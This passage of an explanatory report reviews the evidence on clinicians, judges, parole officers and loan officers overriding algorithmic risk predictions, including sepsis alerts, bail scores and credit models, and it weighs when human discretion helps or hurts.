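Comparing patients by whether their hospital had the system is better than comparing them by whether a doctor believed the alert, because the first comparison doesn't depend on a clinician's opinion of the patient. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) studied a program that predicts when patients will suddenly get worse. It compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals with the program to those who reached it at hospitals still waiting for it. Mortality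 within 30 days was lower at hospitals with the program, according to *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*. Hospitals can still differ in other ways.

The program also limited the demands on ward staff's attention. It produced only 2.8 alerts per 100 patients a day, and specially trained nurses reviewed each flagged patient's records remotely before contacting the hospital's rapid-response team. The lower mortality is therefore evidence for the model combined with nurse review.

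*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19 percent lower risk of death with an alert system. Hospitals often introduce these systems along with new training and treatment protocols, so before-and-after studies cannot easily separate the software's effect from the effects of those other changes.

### What has happened to the two systems since

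In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems, with the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases in each. Between 13 and 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent of those flagged by the old version. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. It flagged cases a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

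Staff would still have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. At five minutes each, that takes between 1 hour 45 minutes and almost 3 hours per case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

The same score also meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60 percent of cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory in Atlanta needed 37. A score of 25 would have triggered an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, so a doctor who moves between hospitals can't interpret scores the same way at each. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health care organizations still had the old one. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to test whether the new model reduces deaths.

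The sepsis alert in the FDA's figures is a commercial descendant of TREWS, made by Bayesian Health. The FDA cleared it for sale on April 30, 2026. Company officials call it the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before a clinician suspects it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. This kind of clearance means that the FDA considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and does not require proof that it saves lives.

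The product missed one of its targets. The company had to show with 95 percent confidence that the product detected more than 80 percent of septic stays, but the estimate was 79.4 percent, with a lower confidence bound of 74.2 percent. The FDA cleared it based on all the evidence, including how well individual flags performed. Under the approved use, clinicians must combine the flag with their own assessment. To help them, the software lists clinical factors that may have contributed to the flag, which makes the product less opaque than a score alone.

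### When the clinician knows something the software does not

Allergy alerts are the clearest example of clinicians overriding software because of private information, and reviewers judged most of those overrides appropriate.

In ultrasound, the person holding the probe decides which part of the body to show and which measurements to take, so the AI works only with what that person gives it (Elnaeem, 2026, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*). If the view is poor or mislabeled, the AI can return a confident wrong answer. The sonographer may know about the problem, while a doctor who later sees only the saved image and the measurement may not. The sonographer's observation is a reason to discard the output and scan again, even though it does not point to a different diagnosis.

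### When both read the same image

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI about a scan usually has no such advantage, unless she knows the patient's history or has older scans. Her disagreement can still be valuable because she and the AI make different mistakes. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* quotes the radiologist Curtis Langlotz on a hypothetical AI that finds 95 percent of lung nodules, while radiologists find 90 percent. If their misses were independent, then out of 1,000 nodules, both would find 855, only the AI would find 95, only the radiologist would find 45, and both would miss 5.

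The radiologist and the AI would therefore disagree about 140 nodules, and the radiologist would be right about 45 of them, almost a third. Always siding with the AI because it is more accurate would miss those 45. Accepting every nodule that either one reports would miss only 5, but would also include both sets of false alarms. In practice, the same faint nodules are probably hard for both to detect, which would reduce the benefit of a second reader.

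In hospital records, it is easier to see how often clinicians and AI systems disagree than to see who was right. The rejection rates that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reported for blood clots have this limitation. But a reader can still catch the AI's errors when both examine the same image, as second readers did in breast screening.

An AI's errors are harder to catch when its output comes without an explanation. Charles Kahn, the editor of a journal on AI in radiology, told Knowable Magazine that clinicians may wonder whether an apparent abnormality is real or whether they are missing something the AI has picked up.

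*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is an observational study of radiologists at a major American hospital. Three departments used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and children's bone age. In all three, the tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgments and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain.

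Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final judgments. When a result conflicted with what they had seen, they went back to the image to look for an explanation, then reconsidered both their own reading and the AI's. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation," although the radiologists were examining the image, since the tool could not explain its results. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the tools contributed little to their decisions.

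This was a qualitative field study, so it shows how one department got some use out of an opaque tool, but not that the department's diagnoses became more accurate. The departments also used different tools for different tasks. A radiologist can look again at the spot where a lung nodule is suspected, but an estimate of bone age is a single number for the whole hand, which gives her much less to check.

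## What happens when judges and parole officers override risk scores

In the city with the most careful evidence, most bail judges who overrode a risk score did worse than the score alone would have, although about a tenth did better. The evidence on sentencing and parole is weaker, and some of it does not measure how well officials predict.

Courts and parole agencies use risk scores for four kinds of decisions. In each, some information that would help evaluate an override stays hidden.

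| Decision | What the official decides | What nobody can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | Whether a defendant goes free before trial | What detained defendants would have done |
| Sentencing | Whether a convicted person goes to prison, and for how long | What the prisoner would have done outside |
| Parole release | Whether a prisoner leaves before the sentence ends | What prisoners denied parole would have done |
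| Parole supervision | How closely an officer monitors someone already released | How that person would have done at another level |

### Why raw comparisons mislead

The first three decisions suffer from selective labels, because reoffending is visible only among people who are free. Suppose a score recommends releasing 100 defendants before trial, and a judge releases 80 of them but overrides the score to detain the other 20. Of the 80, 12 later miss a court date or are arrested again. No one can tell from the court's records how many of the 20 detained defendants would have done the same. If 10 would have, the judge picked out a much riskier group, but if none would have, she jailed 20 people needlessly.

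When a judge releases someone against the score's advice, the outcome is visible but easy to misread. Suppose the score recommends detaining another 100 defendants, and the judge releases 50 of them. If 15 of the 50 get into trouble, their rate is 30 percent, twice that of the low-scoring first group. This difference shows only that people with high scores are riskier than people with low ones. The judge still chose well if the 50 she kept in jail would have had a rate of 50 percent.

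### How random assignment helps

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided this problem by studying a large mid-Atlantic city where the court's shift schedule largely determined which judge heard a case. Judges working comparable shifts therefore saw similar defendants, much as they would have under random assignment.

The researchers first estimated how often defendants with risk scores at or below a given cutoff would get into trouble if all of them were released. Suppose one judge releases 80 percent of such defendants and 13 percent of those released get into trouble, while another releases 90 percent and 14 percent of those released get into trouble. Because both judges saw similar defendants, the trend suggests a rate of 15 percent for a judge who released everyone. The researchers fitted a line through the results for all 62 judges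 and read off its value at a 100 percent release rate. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to extend far beyond the data.

They then repeated this for many cutoffs, each time calculating the rate of misconduct that would result from releasing only the defendants the score ranked safest, such as the safest 80 percent.

Finally, they compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate expected if the score had been used to release the same share. This separates a judge's skill at judging risk from her willingness to accept it. If she is stricter than the score's designers but ranks defendants in the same order, the two rates will be the same. If her rate is higher, she released riskier people than the score would have.

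Without random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the score could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on assumptions about the detained defendants.

### Bail judges against the score

The study covered 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest. They overrode 12 percent of release recommendations and 54 percent of detention recommendations.

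The score was a simple sum of points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, condensed to a number from 1 to 6. Judges saw only the condensed number, but they had the full list of inputs and had learned the points system in training, so they could have worked out the total themselves. A score like this is opaque only in practice, because a judge with a long list of cases is unlikely to do the arithmetic.

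Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, compared with following the score at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the score, and that 69 percent did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The second estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

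Judges can do worse than chance by detaining people who are safer on average than those they release, and the averages suggest that this happened here. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released got into trouble. The estimated rate for all defendants, including the detained ones, was only 14.7 percent. Out of 1,000 defendants, that means about 132 cases of misconduct among the 830 released, and 147 if everyone had been released. The 170 detained defendants would have added only about 15 cases, a rate of 9 percent. The 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of one point, so the gap between it and 15.9 percent could be due to chance, but the comparison with the score is firmer.

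The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. This suggests that the results don't simply reflect judges trying to prevent the worst crimes and worrying less about missed court dates, as some may have been. A more sophisticated machine-learning model would have done better than an estimated 95 percent of the judges.

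These findings may not apply to other scores. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the first randomized field trial of a bail score, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the score's recommendations followed them about 70 percent of the time, but their error rates were not significantly different from those of judges who decided without them. Ben-Michael and colleagues further analyzed bail decisions and found that the tool made more errors than judges working alone, apparently because it recommended cash bail too readily. Judges who overrode that tool may often have been right.

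### What the better judges did differently

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city had a report on each defendant with information the score did not use. It gave the defendant's race, gender, address and telephone number, and described the charges in detail. In about a tenth of cases, a pretrial officer had also noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim or signs of mental illness.

The judges generally made up their minds from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from jail. The study therefore tests what judges can add by reading a file, and provides little evidence about what they might learn from a proper interview.

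The results for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best ones confidently, so Angelova and colleagues compared a group that had probably done worse than the score with a group that had a better chance of beating it. The two groups overrode the score about equally often and treated the information used to calculate it in much the same way. Experience, political party and legal training did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

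The weaker and better judges differed most clearly in how they used the rest of the report. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release defendants who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release defendants with aggravating factors or a violent charge involving an adult, although these did predict misconduct.

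The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the drop in releases did not detectably reduce misconduct by defendants.

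Even so, most of the gap remains unexplained. The weaker group's decisions led to 3.5 points more misconduct than following the score would have, and only about 1 point of that came from how they consistently used the recorded information. Much of the rest may come from inconsistency, with judges treating similar defendants differently for no reason recorded in the files.

Better prediction may also not fully explain the better judges' advantage. These judges were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order pretrial supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs or alcohol. If these measures kept some defendants out of trouble, the judges would have lower misconduct rates even if they were no better at telling who was dangerous. Angelova and colleagues interpret the conditions as a sign that the better judges understood what defendants needed. This is plausible, but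 their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

In the forecasting experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, a list of inputs helped people adjust an algorithm's predictions. The bail judges had such a list, but most of them still made worse decisions than they would have by following the score. They may have known which facts the score left out without knowing which of those facts mattered.

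### When judges mention the score

Court records cannot show why a judge followed or ignored a score, and the judge's own explanation may not either. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges who made pretrial release decisions in four large American courts. Many doubted the scores' accuracy but relied on them when short of time. One said a score was useful when he had just run into court and had not read the file.

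Judges were more willing to dismiss a score when it conflicted with their view of the charge. One described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched the same judge interrupt a public defender who cited a low score in asking for a defendant's release. The judge ordered detention because the case involved a gun with an extended magazine.

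Judges often announced in court that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When they departed from it, they said they did so "despite" the score. One admitted that he sometimes cited the score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. Recommendations may protect judges from blame in this way, and Albright interprets their influence on bail decisions similarly in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. A judge who cites the score may have reached the decision without it.

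The current charge is a questionable reason to override a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Kleinberg and colleagues in which bail judges tended to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. Still, the judge in the gun case may have thought that a new crime would be unusually harmful, even if it was unlikely. That would justify a lower threshold for detention even if the score was right.

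### Sentencing has other aims

At sentencing, a judge may fully accept a risk score and still have a good reason to depart from it, because a sentence also reflects how much punishment someone deserves. Bail judges, by contrast, are supposed to consider only what the defendant might do before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use the term "omitted payoff problem" for decisions that serve aims the score does not measure.

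In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score to divert low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies from jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. Those who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The score influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people who qualified.

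Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the score reduced reoffending, partly because judges were more lenient with young defendants than the score recommended. Youth is among the strongest predictors of crime, so young defendants get high scores, but courts have traditionally regarded them as less to blame. After Virginia introduced the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points. In most of these overrides, judges were probably deciding how much punishment was deserved, so a later arrest would not prove them wrong.

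Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the same reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions, and that earlier research therefore exaggerated judges' errors. The objection is serious but probably not decisive, because when Angelova and colleagues analyzed defendants separately by age, race, education and severity of charge, they found that in every group at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the score.

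### Forecasts for a parole board

Pennsylvania's parole board used a model too complicated to check by hand. It was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. For each prisoner, it predicted an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for a nonviolent crime or no arrest, and rated how reliable the forecast was. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no other advanced machine-learning system in use for predicting crime in criminal justice decisions.

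*An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) compares parole decisions made with and without a forecast as the forecasts were being introduced. In the second half of 2012, some forecasts were ready before the parole interview and others were not, for reasons that mostly had little to do with the prisoner. Among prisoners at their first review, the board released 58 percent of those with a forecast and 62 percent of those without.

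Board members often departed from even the most reliable forecasts. The following figures are for prisoners serving time for nonviolent offenses.

| Highly reliable forecast | Released when the board lacked the forecast | Released when the board had it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent arrest | 54% | 39% |
| Nonviolent arrest | 51% | 52% |
| No arrest | 70% | 73% |

The parole board tended to release people with better forecasts even before it could see the forecasts. Berk's explanation is, in effect, that the board and the model used much of the same information, such as behavior in prison.

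Nevertheless, rearrests fell after the forecasts were introduced. Berk compared parolees from before and after the change, allowing for the trend over time. The odds of a violent arrest under supervision, relative to no arrest, fell by 34 percent, and the odds of a nonviolent arrest fell by 19 percent. Berk's figures imply that the share of parolees arrested fell from about 35 to 30 percent.

This is reasonable evidence that introducing the forecasts helped, although they may not be the only cause of the improvement. Board members had also taken part in discussions about risk, which Berk thinks may have made them look at cases more closely. The study does not show whether their overrides were right. When the board refused parole to someone with a forecast of no arrest, that person stayed in prison, so the forecast could not be tested.

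Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, note that boards can deny parole to low-risk prisoners who could safely leave. The New York board may have made this mistake when it first refused Glenn Rodríguez parole.

### Stricter supervision in Georgia

Selective labels are less of a problem for parole supervision, because everyone under supervision is already free. But the officer's decision can change the outcome it is supposed to predict.

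*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied people released on parole in Georgia from 2013 to 2015. A score from 1 to 10 determined the recommended level of supervision: standard for 1 to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialized for 9 and 10. Officers could choose a different level. The analysis used 8,352 cases with scores next to a threshold (5, 6, 8 or 9), where a small difference in score changed the recommendation.

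The paper's main table lists 1,254 overrides to stricter supervision and 941 to looser supervision, but the two labels are probably switched. The paper's breakdown by risk level adds up to 941 stricter and 1,254 looser, and the averages in the main table also fit those counts.

Stricter overrides were associated with three-year rearrest rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. Looser overrides were not associated with a detectable change. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers' discretion can improve on the algorithm.

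That conclusion does not follow if it means that officers predicted risk better than the score did. Suppose stricter supervision lowers anyone's chance of rearrest by 6 percentage points. An officer who chose parolees for stricter supervision at random would then get the same result as the officers in Georgia. Showing that officers had spotted risks the score missed would require knowing how the same parolees would have done under the recommended level of supervision.

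The supervision may not have caused the drop. Assamidanov and Powell emphasize that parolees were randomly assigned to officers, but they compare parolees who received an override with those who did not, and the officers chose who received one. Random assignment would help more if the study compared officers who override often with officers who rarely do, much as the bail study compared lenient and strict judges.

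Assamidanov and Powell argue that the officers' choices should have made the benefit look smaller than it was, because officers were stricter with people convicted of violent crimes. But the parolees whom officers moved up were also a year older on average than those whose officers followed the score, and had fewer arrests for felonies and drug offenses. When the researchers accounted for criminal history, the estimated benefit shrank from 8 points to 6. The estimate should have grown if officers had picked people whose records made rearrest more likely.

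The looser overrides are harder to interpret. If closer supervision generally prevents rearrests, relaxing it should cause some, but there was no detectable increase. Officers may have chosen the right people to supervise less closely, or the level of supervision may matter less than the results of the stricter overrides suggest. Either way, the looser overrides apparently saved staff time with little effect on rearrests.

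### Overrides of the LS/CMI

Research on another widely used tool, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), seems to support the opposite conclusion. The assessor adds up 43 items about a person's history and circumstances, and the total determines which of five risk categories the person falls into. Anyone can check the sum, but staff who later see only "high risk" may not know what produced it. The assessor can override the category.

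*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) covers 40,539 people assessed with an Ontario version of the inventory. Assessors overrode the risk category in 15.4 percent of cases, and 94.1 percent of those overrides raised it. The adjusted categories predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023), a study of the version for young people, cites earlier research with similar results, including a 2018 analysis of the LS/CMI by Guay and Parent.

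*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use in structured risk assessments* (2025), which covered 21 studies and eight tools, reached the same conclusion. In the studies that separately analyzed people whose risk levels were overridden, the AUROC, the measure used earlier for the sepsis models, was 0.67 for the original levels and 0.59 after the override. The overrides therefore removed nearly half of the tools' advantage over guessing.

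These studies are better evidence about prediction than the Georgia study because they test whether the new category fits what people went on to do. But like the Georgia study, they can mislead when an override changes what someone does. Suppose an assessor correctly sees that a man is more dangerous than his score suggests and moves him up a category. If the extra supervision or treatment then keeps him out of trouble, the override counts as a mistake in these studies, though his clean record would have counted as a success in Georgia.

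A parole department could separate the two effects by asking officers to record every override they want to make, then carrying out a random half of those overrides. If the people left at the recommended level reoffended more often than others with the same score, the officers would have seen something that the score didn't reflect.

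## What happens when lenders and bankers override financial models

Loan officers can improve on a credit model when they learn something about a borrower that the model does not use. But many also have reasons to lend that are unrelated to the borrower's ability to repay, such as a sales target. Field data show both effects, sometimes at the same company.

### Hard and soft information

Research on lending distinguishes hard information from soft information. Hard information is verifiable, structured data such as income or spending. Soft information is what a loan officer learns in conversation or over a long relationship and cannot easily turn into structured data, such as whether a borrower's explanation for a bad year is believable. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses Liberti and Petersen's version of this distinction to study when loan officers improve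 on an AI system.

Soft information is often private, because the model has no record of the conversations it comes from. Hard information usually overlaps with the model's data, since the officer and the model use the same bank statements. But a large order that a customer signed this morning is hard information that the model may not have yet. A model may also use data related to soft information, such as a business's online posts.

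### A slider for credit limits

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes a field experiment with 428 suppliers that lent to their business customers by letting them pay later. All the suppliers subscribed to a credit-scoring service whose neural network estimated how likely each customer was to pay on time. The service turned this estimate into a score and a recommended credit limit.

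On November 30, 2018, the service gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit and told them to use it to incorporate their "expertise and private information". The other lenders could still depart from the recommendation, but their employers often restricted this. The slider put a lender's own figure in the credit report that many firms required before approving a loan. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, rather than lenders' judgment with the model alone.

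Before the experiment, the amount lent differed from the recommended limit by about 51 percent on average. This gap grew by about 18 percentage points more among lenders with the slider than among the others. Lenders with the slider moved credit from some customers to others, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, but did not lend more in total.

Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13 percent more for lenders with the slider. The improvement was detectable only among privately held customers with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. Costello and colleagues suggest that modern models can already draw on sources such as social media, which leaves the lender less to add. Firms without accounts may also differ in other ways, such as size, so the lack of accounts may not explain the result.

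The slider worsened payment performance among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Lenders with the slider also saw a much larger rise in total orders, so they may have knowingly accepted late payments to gain sales. The score measured only the risk of late payment, so an override that looks like a mistake by that measure may serve another aim, as with sentencing.

Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence that lenders' discretion can reduce credit risk, but two months is a short time to judge it. The researchers did not register the customer groups in advance, although an automated search later found similar ones. Costello also sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

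### A lender that brought its officers back

From 2021 to mid-2023, a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, let an AI system make all its loan decisions. Regulators then capped its interest rates at 24 percent, so the lender could no longer cover high risks by raising rates. Competition was also pushing it to lend to a wider range of businesses, for which soft information (the kind that is hard to quantify) seemed more important. The company hired experienced loan officers and let them make the final decisions.

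The AI system uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or rejection. It also suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term, even when it recommends rejection. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer sets the final terms and records the reasons.

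Chen and colleagues analyzed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended rejecting 61 percent of those loans. The officers were also more generous than the AI on every term.

| Average terms | AI recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

Nobody can observe what the company would have earned on the AI's terms, so the researchers estimated it. In their worked example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 percent interest, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8 percent. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company made 5,933 yuan in profit. The researchers assumed that with half the limit, the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid it on the same schedule. At the AI's interest rate, the profit would then have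 been 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is the difference, 2,442 yuan, or 2.44 percent of the amount drawn.

When the AI had recommended rejection, the researchers assumed the company would have lent the money to someone else, at the average rate on loans approved the month before. They kept the rest of the calculation the same.

By this method, the average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan with the officers' terms and 12,109 with the AI's. The officers' gain over the AI averaged only 0.21 percent of the amount drawn, and their terms reduced profit on about 43 percent of the loans.

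Even this small gain may not reflect better judgment about borrowers, because it came mostly from lending more. In the worked example, the officer's terms earned 5.9 percent of the amount lent, while the AI's would have earned 7.0 percent. If the company could have lent the other 50,000 yuan to a similar borrower on similar terms, following the AI would have been more profitable. Across the sample, the officers approved about 27 percent more credit but earned only about 9 percent more profit. They added value if the company could not otherwise have lent the money, but perhaps not if funds were scarce.

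The method also cannot show whether the officers were right to lend to people the AI would have turned down. It assumes that the risk of default would have been the same under the AI's recommendations, even though the AI would have rejected those people to avoid risky borrowers. Roughly 16 percent of the loans went into default, which the company defines as a payment more than ten days late, but it generally recovered at least the principal. Its methods included contacting borrowers' relatives to shame them into paying, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy, so equally generous lending could lose much more money elsewhere.

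The sample also leaves out every rejected applicant, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping their records. This is the selective labels problem again. Chen and colleagues argue that it matters little here because, according to the company, officers rarely reject anyone the AI approves. Nearly all the missing applicants would then be people whom both rejected, and in their cases there is no override to evaluate. The argument is reasonable if the company is right, but the data cannot confirm that it is.

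### When the officers added value

The officers' written reasons often contained soft information. One noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. The officers' average gain was 0.21 percentage points of the amount drawn, but comparing different kinds of loans is more informative. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the gain was when each condition applied.

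| Condition | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Soft information* | | | |
| Long written comments | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Comments on business prospects | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Family support | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
| *Personal ties and pressure* | | | |
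| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Application from a remote region | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind on approvals that day | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| *Algorithm aversion and fatigue* | | | |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Busiest hours of the day | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
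| Just before or after a holiday | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

The officers did worse with borrowers from their own home province, which suggests that favoritism outweighed any advantage from soft information they had through understanding the local economy better. Applications from remote regions pose a different problem. Officers are supposed to visit the employees who submit applications, partly to stop them from misrepresenting borrowers, and they probably visit distant ones less often.

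The company also pressured officers to approve loans quickly. A large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time, and officers who were behind made less profitable changes to the AI's terms.

The two measures of algorithm aversion are less convincing. Chen and colleagues reason that the AI is better at handling borrowers with several loans, so officers who override it in these cases probably distrust it. One officer told them, "we have better judgement than the model." But officers may override it because they find these cases hard. The other measure, asking for documents that the AI has already processed, could be a sensible way to catch an input error. This result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for all the other conditions. Questioning a model can also help. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026)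 describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically.

All these differences depend on how the researchers estimated profit under the AI's terms. When they assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount as they actually did, capped at the AI's limit, only two of the five results for soft information remained statistically significant, while all three for ties and pressure did. The evidence that bad incentives make overrides worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that soft information improves them.

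On July 1, 2024, the company began explicitly considering loan quality when it evaluated officers. The new policy gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans approved over the previous 12 months. Family support and business prospects then became more useful, and the harm associated with shared origins shrank by about four fifths. The officers could apparently use soft information well and avoid favoritism, but they did so more when loan quality affected their pay.

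The policy did not solve every problem. Officers who were behind on approvals did even worse than before, perhaps because the number of loans still counted for half of the evaluation. The effects of fatigue and the two measures of algorithm aversion also grew. The company had no comparison group under the old policy, and at about the same time it separated the department that approved loans from the one that found borrowers. Some of the changes may be due to that reorganization.

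### Car loans with and without underwriters

Starting in 2013, an American car lender randomly assigned about two million applications to either an algorithm or a human underwriter, which led to 140,000 loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) report in *Rise of the Machines* that the loans underwritten by the algorithm earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate than those underwritten by people.

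The underwriters did not see the machine's recommendations, so these results do not measure overrides. But they show how underwriters perform under incentives that would also affect their overrides. A car dealer typically sends a buyer's application to several lenders, which then bid for the loan. According to Jansen and colleagues, underwriters earned a monthly commission, which gave them a personal reason to win the bidding. They offered interest rates 0.44 percentage points lower on average than the machine did, which helps win loans but makes each one less profitable.

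The effect of these incentives is clearest near a limit the lender set. If a high-risk borrower wanted a loan worth more than 125 percent of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate. Human underwriters approved an unusually large number of loans just below this limit, and those loans went to riskier borrowers. In a 2021 presentation, Jansen and colleagues reported that just below the limit, machine-underwritten loans were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years than human-underwritten ones. Across all loans, the difference was 1.6 points. A borrower's ability to repay does not suddenly change at 125 percent, so soft information cannot easily explain why the loans cluster there. The underwriters seem to have sought risky loans on which they could still make a competitive bid.

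Loan complexity was a problem as well as incentives. People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on complex ones. The researchers measured complexity by the likely size of errors in predicting default. Human judgment was therefore least useful in difficult cases, where its defenders often say it is most useful. Chen and colleagues describe similar findings by Liu at another Chinese small-business lender, where loan officers used fewer pieces of hard information than a machine-learning model and gave too much weight to the most noticeable ones.

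This can be reconciled with the slider experiment, in which discretion helped most with customers about whom little was publicly known. Cases can be difficult for different reasons. Someone who knows the borrower can supply facts missing from the data, but a person has no such advantage when the data include all the relevant facts and the difficulty is in combining them. The suppliers had known their customers for about ten years on average, whereas a car underwriter mostly had an application form.

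### When bankers see only what the model sees

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 27 bankers at a large German savings bank. The researchers trained a neural network to predict defaults on personal loans from seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan. The bankers saw the same seven facts for ten past loans each and had no private information. They advised whether to invest in each loan, then saw the AI's risk rating and gave their final advice.

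The bankers' final advice matched the AI's recommendation, which they had not seen, 70 percent of the time. Their advice was 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's. This difference was not statistically significant, although with so few bankers the true loss could be somewhat larger. Because exactly one side is right when yes-or-no advice conflicts, these figures imply that the bankers were right in a little under half of their disagreements with the AI, about what one would expect from people with no extra information.

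The bankers' involvement did make customers more likely to follow the advice. The researchers asked 130 customers to decide whether to invest in ten of the loans, before and after receiving advice. They told some customers that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. The second group followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often, after adjustment for differences in the advice. A third group received the banker's advice without learning that an AI had contributed, and followed it about as often as the second group did. Customers therefore do not seem to have thought that a banker working with an AI was better than a banker alone.

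A further online experiment suggested that the banker made people feel more comfortable relying on the advice, but did not make them think it was more accurate. The customers benefited from this trust because the advice was right for seven of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust could harm customers if the AI were unreliable. A banker's approval can persuade people to follow a model even if the banker has added nothing to its prediction.

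### Telling an observation from a pretext

The same note in a loan file can be good evidence or an excuse, depending on which officer wrote it, and someone who reads only that file cannot tell which it is. Suppose a model puts a borrower's risk of default at 20 percent. A careful officer reports family support for 30 percent of borrowers who repay and 10 percent of those who default. By the odds rule, her note lowers the estimate to about 8 percent. Another officer needs more approvals and counts any vague promise from a relative as family support. He reports it for 60 percent of borrowers who repay and 50 percent of those who default, so his note lowers the estimate only to about 17 percent.

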